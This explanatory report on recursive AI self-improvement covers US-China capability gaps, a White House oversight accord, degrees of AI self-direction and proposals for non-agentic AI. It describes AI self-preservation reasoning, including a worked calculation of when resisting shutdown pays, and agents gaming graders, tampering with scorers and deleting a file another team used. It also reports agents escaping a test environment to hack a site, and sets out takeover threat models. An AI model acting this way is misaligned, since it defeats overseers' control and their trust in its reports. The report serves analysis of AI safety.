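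Keeping a model private would stop criminals from misusing it and make it harder for rivals to copy. It would also give a few companies, and a few people within them, sole use of the most capable AI in the world. Mills's sources worried about controlling the models, and nothing in her report suggests that anyone is planning a coup. But a policy that employees favour for safety reasons could create the exclusive access that worries Forethought.

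Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it is responsible for its own use of models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The Forethought report suggests that companies should check their models for hidden loyalties and give several independent groups access to the most powerful capabilities. Companies could give government evaluators and outside auditors this access without releasing the models publicly. Anthropic's recommended industry standard on misuse by a company's own chief executive addresses the same danger.

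### The United States and China at the end of 2026

The real gap between the United States and China is close to the one in the example. In *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026), Dan Wang estimates that the leading American companies are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and are also some months behind the best public models.

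The unreleased American models make the true gap larger. If they are three months ahead of the public ones, for instance, and the Chinese companies have no similar unreleased models, the lead is nine to twelve months.

Wang also estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. The gap between the largest individual sites is wider. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has chips equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. By late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower the share to about 5.5 per cent.

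Neither site represents its country's whole effort. By August, Horinger had received only about a tenth of the Huawei chips of the type it mainly uses, and Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed it. Several companies share Colossus 2, including Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business. For a national project that could use chips at many sites, Wang's factor of seven is the better guide. Comparing single sites matters more for training runs that need very many chips close together.

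China is unlikely to close this gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They think American export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up, although its chips should improve substantially by 2030. If AI takes over research while the gap is this wide, the last row of the table probably best describes what would happen, unless Chinese companies can steal or copy what they lack.

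The United States and China may not be pursuing the same goal. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers don't aim to achieve AGI and are more interested in putting AI to use. If so, Americans who accelerate because they fear that China is rushing to build superintelligence may be responding to a plan that doesn't exist. However, work on self-improvement doesn't depend only on policymakers' aims. Chinese researchers produced the five-level scale of self-improvement, and a company could automate its research to save money without any national plan to dominate the world.

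### What governments and companies have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks.

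An incident channel could help with deterrence, because a government whose data centre had failed could ask whether its rival was responsible before retaliating. But it wouldn't show either side how far the other had automated its research.

In the United States, the main new commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. In the accord, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of supervision. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor to do the same, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

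The accord had no dates at first, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed that by 31 December they will set up the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same date. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

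None of these commitments, as publicly described, specifically covers automated AI research. The accord lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems as risks. An auditor could treat the ability to do AI research as one of the "capabilities" a company has to monitor, but the company could reasonably reply that it never agreed to this. The public terms of the US-China talks don't mention automated AI research either. For now, it is addressed mostly by the companies' own safety policies, which set different thresholds.

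Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies start tracking AI's role in their research in a standard format, so that they could share the figures if coordination became necessary. They suggest voluntary industry commitments or information-sharing agreements arranged by governments. The standards due in January could require this tracking and let the new auditors check the figures, but the companies have not publicly committed to this.

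## What changes when a system chooses its own goals

A lead in self-improvement benefits a company or state only while the AI does what its owner wants. If the AI began to pursue a different goal, each further advance would make it harder to correct. Many safety researchers therefore see self-direction as the most dangerous capability to add. But self-direction covers a wide range of behavior, from choosing which file to open first to choosing the overall goal of the work.

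### Four degrees of self-direction

| What the system chooses | In the coding assistant | In current agents |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a task | It reads the error log before editing anything | Routine |
| Subgoals | Asked to make payments reliable, it decides to rebuild the date checker | Common, but with poor judgement on long projects |
| What to learn | It notices that it is weak at database queries and practises them | Mainly in research systems |
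| Final goals | It gives up on good code and pursues something else | Disputed and hard to observe |

R-Zero and Absolute Zero choose what to learn, but only within limits that people set. It is harder to judge whether a system chooses its final goals. The physicist Aguirre (2025) says in *Keep the Future Human* that it is easy to produce AI systems with goals that nobody gave them, and that developers train this out of popular models. Training could also leave a system with a final goal that neither its developers nor the system itself chose.

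Definitions of AGI that require autonomy mostly require a system to choose its own steps and subgoals. For example, OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems" have to do most paid work, and in most jobs the employer sets the goal. Voss's "self-directed learning" also requires the system to choose what to learn. Only a few definitions, such as Smart's, which requires freedom from human control, come close to requiring that a system choose its final goals. The autonomy scale in *Levels of AGI* measures how much people let a system do, not whether it chooses its own goals.

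A system can do serious harm without choosing a final goal. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI set the evaluation, but the agents chose to break in to do well on it.

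### Why very different goals could lead to the same behaviour

In a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Nick Bostrom later developed the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the "orthogonality thesis".
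2. Whatever the goal is, a system will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, becoming more capable, and getting more money and computers.
3. It will also achieve more of its present goal if nobody replaces that goal with another.
4. A capable planner therefore has reasons to gain resources, improve itself and resist correction, unless its goals give it stronger reasons not to.

Suppose the coding assistant's only final goal is to keep as many software tests passing as possible, for as long as possible. If the engineers switch it off or give it a different goal, fewer tests will pass, so it has a reason to stop the engineers even though it doesn't fear death or dislike them.

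A system with a more limited goal has weaker reasons to acquire resources or resist shutdown. An assistant whose only goal is to fix one bug by Friday, for under $20, has little use for a data centre. Whether resisting is worthwhile also depends on how likely it is to work. Suppose the assistant has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if people leave it running, and a 10 per cent chance that they will shut it down first. If it doesn't resist, its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. If it resists, and a failed attempt means certain shutdown, its chance is 0.9 times the probability that the attempt works. Resisting is worthwhile only if that probability is above 90 per cent.

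A weak system with this goal should therefore cooperate, while a much more capable system with the same goal might not, so the good behaviour of today's models is limited evidence of how their successors will behave. The calculation would be different for a system that valued accepting correction for its own sake, which is one reason developers try to train models to value it.

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument doesn't show that anyone will build such a planner, or that its goals will be wrong. In *The Problem*, which introduces the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like present methods. Someone could accept the argument about resources but reject this forecast, because training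 might instil the right goals or developers might build powerful systems that don't plan so far ahead.

### What a successor inherits

Self-improvement makes the argument more worrying because a system that keeps getting more capable becomes more likely to succeed if it resists. Self-improvement also gives the system influence over the goals of later systems.

An AI that builds its successor may write the training examples, grade the answers and help decide which version to keep. These choices shape the successor's goals even if the AI doesn't intend them to. If the AI mistakes confident answers for correct ones when grading, for example, it will train its successor to sound confident. InternetUA reports that, in Anthropic research from August, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A small flaw in grading could therefore lead to worse behaviour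 than the cheating it directly rewards.

Errors could also build up over generations. If each new system had a 95 per cent chance of keeping the intended goals, and nobody corrected the failures, the chance that the goals would survive ten generations would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If people caught and repaired four out of five failures, the chance per generation would rise to 99 per cent, and the chance over ten generations to about 90 per cent. These percentages are invented to illustrate how much checks between generations could matter, though a company in a hurry would be tempted to shorten them.

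An AI's desire to preserve its own goals might slow self-improvement. A more capable successor with different goals would threaten the AI's plans as much as its developers' plans, so the AI might refuse to build one until it knew how to pass its goals on. But this isn't slowing self-improvement today, when Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research. It also wouldn't protect people if the AI learned how to pass on its goals and those goals were wrong.

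### AI that could manage without people

An AI system that resisted its owners would still need electricity, chips and repairs, which people now provide. Two proposed milestones mark when it might no longer depend on people for these.

The first is Self-Sustaining AI, from the list by Hendrycks and colleagues. It must keep itself running indefinitely, but this seems to allow a system that earns money online and buys electricity from a human-run power company.

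Cotra sets a harder test in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI systems and the physical infrastructure that supports them count as a "completely self-sufficient AI population" if the systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human being "suddenly dropped dead".

At first the AI systems might only need to keep the power on and make their code more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. To grow further, they would have to use robots to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and build buildings and power stations. They would have to deal with pollution from their own factories and dangers such as geomagnetic storms, and eventually they would need new science.

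The result of the test depends partly on what people have let AI do. A system might know how to run a power station but have no robots to run it with. Cotra sees this as an advantage, since she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work quickly once they can. In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would exist within ten.

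The test is useful for forecasting extinction, because AI systems that killed everyone before passing it would destroy themselves too. But AI systems could take over while people still did essential physical work for them, perhaps under coercion, so Cotra warns against waiting until AI systems pass the test to put safety measures in place. Neither test requires self-direction in the fullest sense, because a population of AI systems could keep itself going for centuries while following an instruction that someone once gave it.

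### General ability without a self-directing agent

Three proposals try to get the benefits of very capable AI without creating an agent that has long-range goals of its own.

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that advanced AI could consist of many separate services. Each would do a limited job with limited resources and then stop. General ability would come from the collection, which could develop a new service whenever someone needed one.

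AI research could work the same way. One service might propose designs for a model, another might train it and a third might test it. The process would be recursive, because better services would help build better ones, but no single agent would rewrite itself or have any stake in the next version. Weco's AIDE² already divides the work in a similar way.

The weak point in Drexler's proposal is the connection between the services. If each service's output automatically sets the next one's task, the collection may pursue a goal even though none of its parts does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends that anyone describing such an arrangement specify how much people do in it and where. In Drexler's proposal, human involvement matters in choosing the next task and in deciding whether to use the result.

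Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and argues that the law should stop anyone from building a system that has all three in full. A system with two of them can still be extremely useful. AlphaFold is highly intelligent about proteins but narrow, and a general assistant can be very capable while people supervise what it does. Aguirre calls such controllable systems "Tool AI". He proposes caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection.

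Autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add later, which is a problem for this plan. Ordinary software can turn a general, intelligent model that only answers questions into an agent that acts on the answers. The plan would probably have to rely mainly on the caps on computing power, because they limit intelligence itself. The caps would also slow self-improvement, which a ban on autonomy alone might not do, since people could use very good AI tools to make better ones.

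In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. The system could help scientists and supervise AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

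A system that only predicts has no obvious reason to resist being switched off. But nobody has shown that a predictor can reach the highest levels of ability without choosing its own experiments. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* uses this point to argue for autonomy. People could also create danger by asking a predictor for plans and carrying them out without thinking.

### Whether competition would reward autonomy anyway

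The usual reply to all three proposals is that companies will build autonomous agents because agents make more money. Aguirre largely agrees that this describes the present. He says companies want to automate a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, and a tool that needs constant supervision can't fully replace a worker. Governments also fear falling behind their rivals.

The pressure to remove human approvals also increases as AI gets faster. Suppose a research project takes 110 days, made up of 100 days of work and 10 days of waiting for people to approve decisions. Removing the approvals would save 9 per cent of the time. If AI did the work ten times as fast, the project would take 20 days with the approvals and 10 without them, so the same safeguard would double its length.

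This is a strong reason to expect systems to choose more of their own steps and subgoals, and perhaps what they learn, but not to expect companies to let them choose their final goals. Customers don't want to buy an accounting agent that might stop doing accounting. Competition makes unintended goals more likely only indirectly, by leading companies to remove people who might have noticed them.

Customers will also pay for reliability, and a government can change what is profitable. Strict liability of the kind Aguirre proposes would make full autonomy expensive, although a country that feared its rivals might not enforce it. Bengio's idea seems the best suited to a competitive market, because a company could keep its agents and use a Scientist AI to check them. The checks would still add cost and delay.

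### How well agents keep to the goals people give them

Current agents often pursue a good score at the expense of what people wanted. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. The security company Gray Swan has compared how often different models cheat, using a test that has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The test counts tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose as cheating. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

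The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

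The differences are so large that cheating can't be an unavoidable result of making models capable. But even at the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent of tasks, an agent would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, if it cheated independently on each. Real tasks may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the true figure could be much lower.

A model's rate of reward hacking can also change with the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report the fault.

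Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7 per cent of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams where agents could see one another's earlier submissions, 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without any example to copy.

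Rejecting cheats did not stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came before the system accepted a cheat, but once it had accepted one, 82 per cent of warned agents still cheated.

The agents' weights never changed, so this wasn't a lasting change of goals. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both acts as permission and shows agents a method that works. The cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent of the others. It mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. For self-improvement, the unanswered question is what would happen if accepted cheats entered the next model's training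 data.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. In a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 research agents, described by the technology site tbreak, the agents solved 37 mathematical problems honestly before one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and the agents used it to pass the other 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents objected, by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating. A company that gives its research to thousands of agents would need to give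 the honest ones, or people monitoring them, the power to stop it.

### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions that matter on Earth, and that even a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He puts the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

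Speaking as a private citizen in an interview, he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down.

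Christiano's reasoning begins with self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that he worries most in the short term about the automation of AI development, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labour. In the September statement reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), he says that reinforcement learning trains models to get as much reward as possible. This could lead them to seek power and resources for ends that correlate with reward but not with what people want. He thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical.

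He also doubts that developers could stop in time. He thinks their security is so weak that a rival could steal a dangerous model or the methods behind it and continue the work. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which he thinks might take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share this view.

The figures are one expert's judgement, but they are consistent with each other. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A one-in-three chance of superintelligence and a one-in-two chance of losing control of it would give a risk of about 17 per cent for the year. Several approaches together might do better than any one alone, and companies might slow down, so a figure nearer 10 per cent is reasonable on his assumptions.

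The assumption about speed is the most doubtful. If the recent acceleration fades or chips run short, superintelligence could take much longer than a year, and people would have more time to work on control. The low cheating rates of the newest models are a weaker objection, because Christiano expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations and is concerned about the systems after those. Patel summarises the hope that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. People would then be relying on AI to give its successors the right goals before people knew whether its own goals were right.
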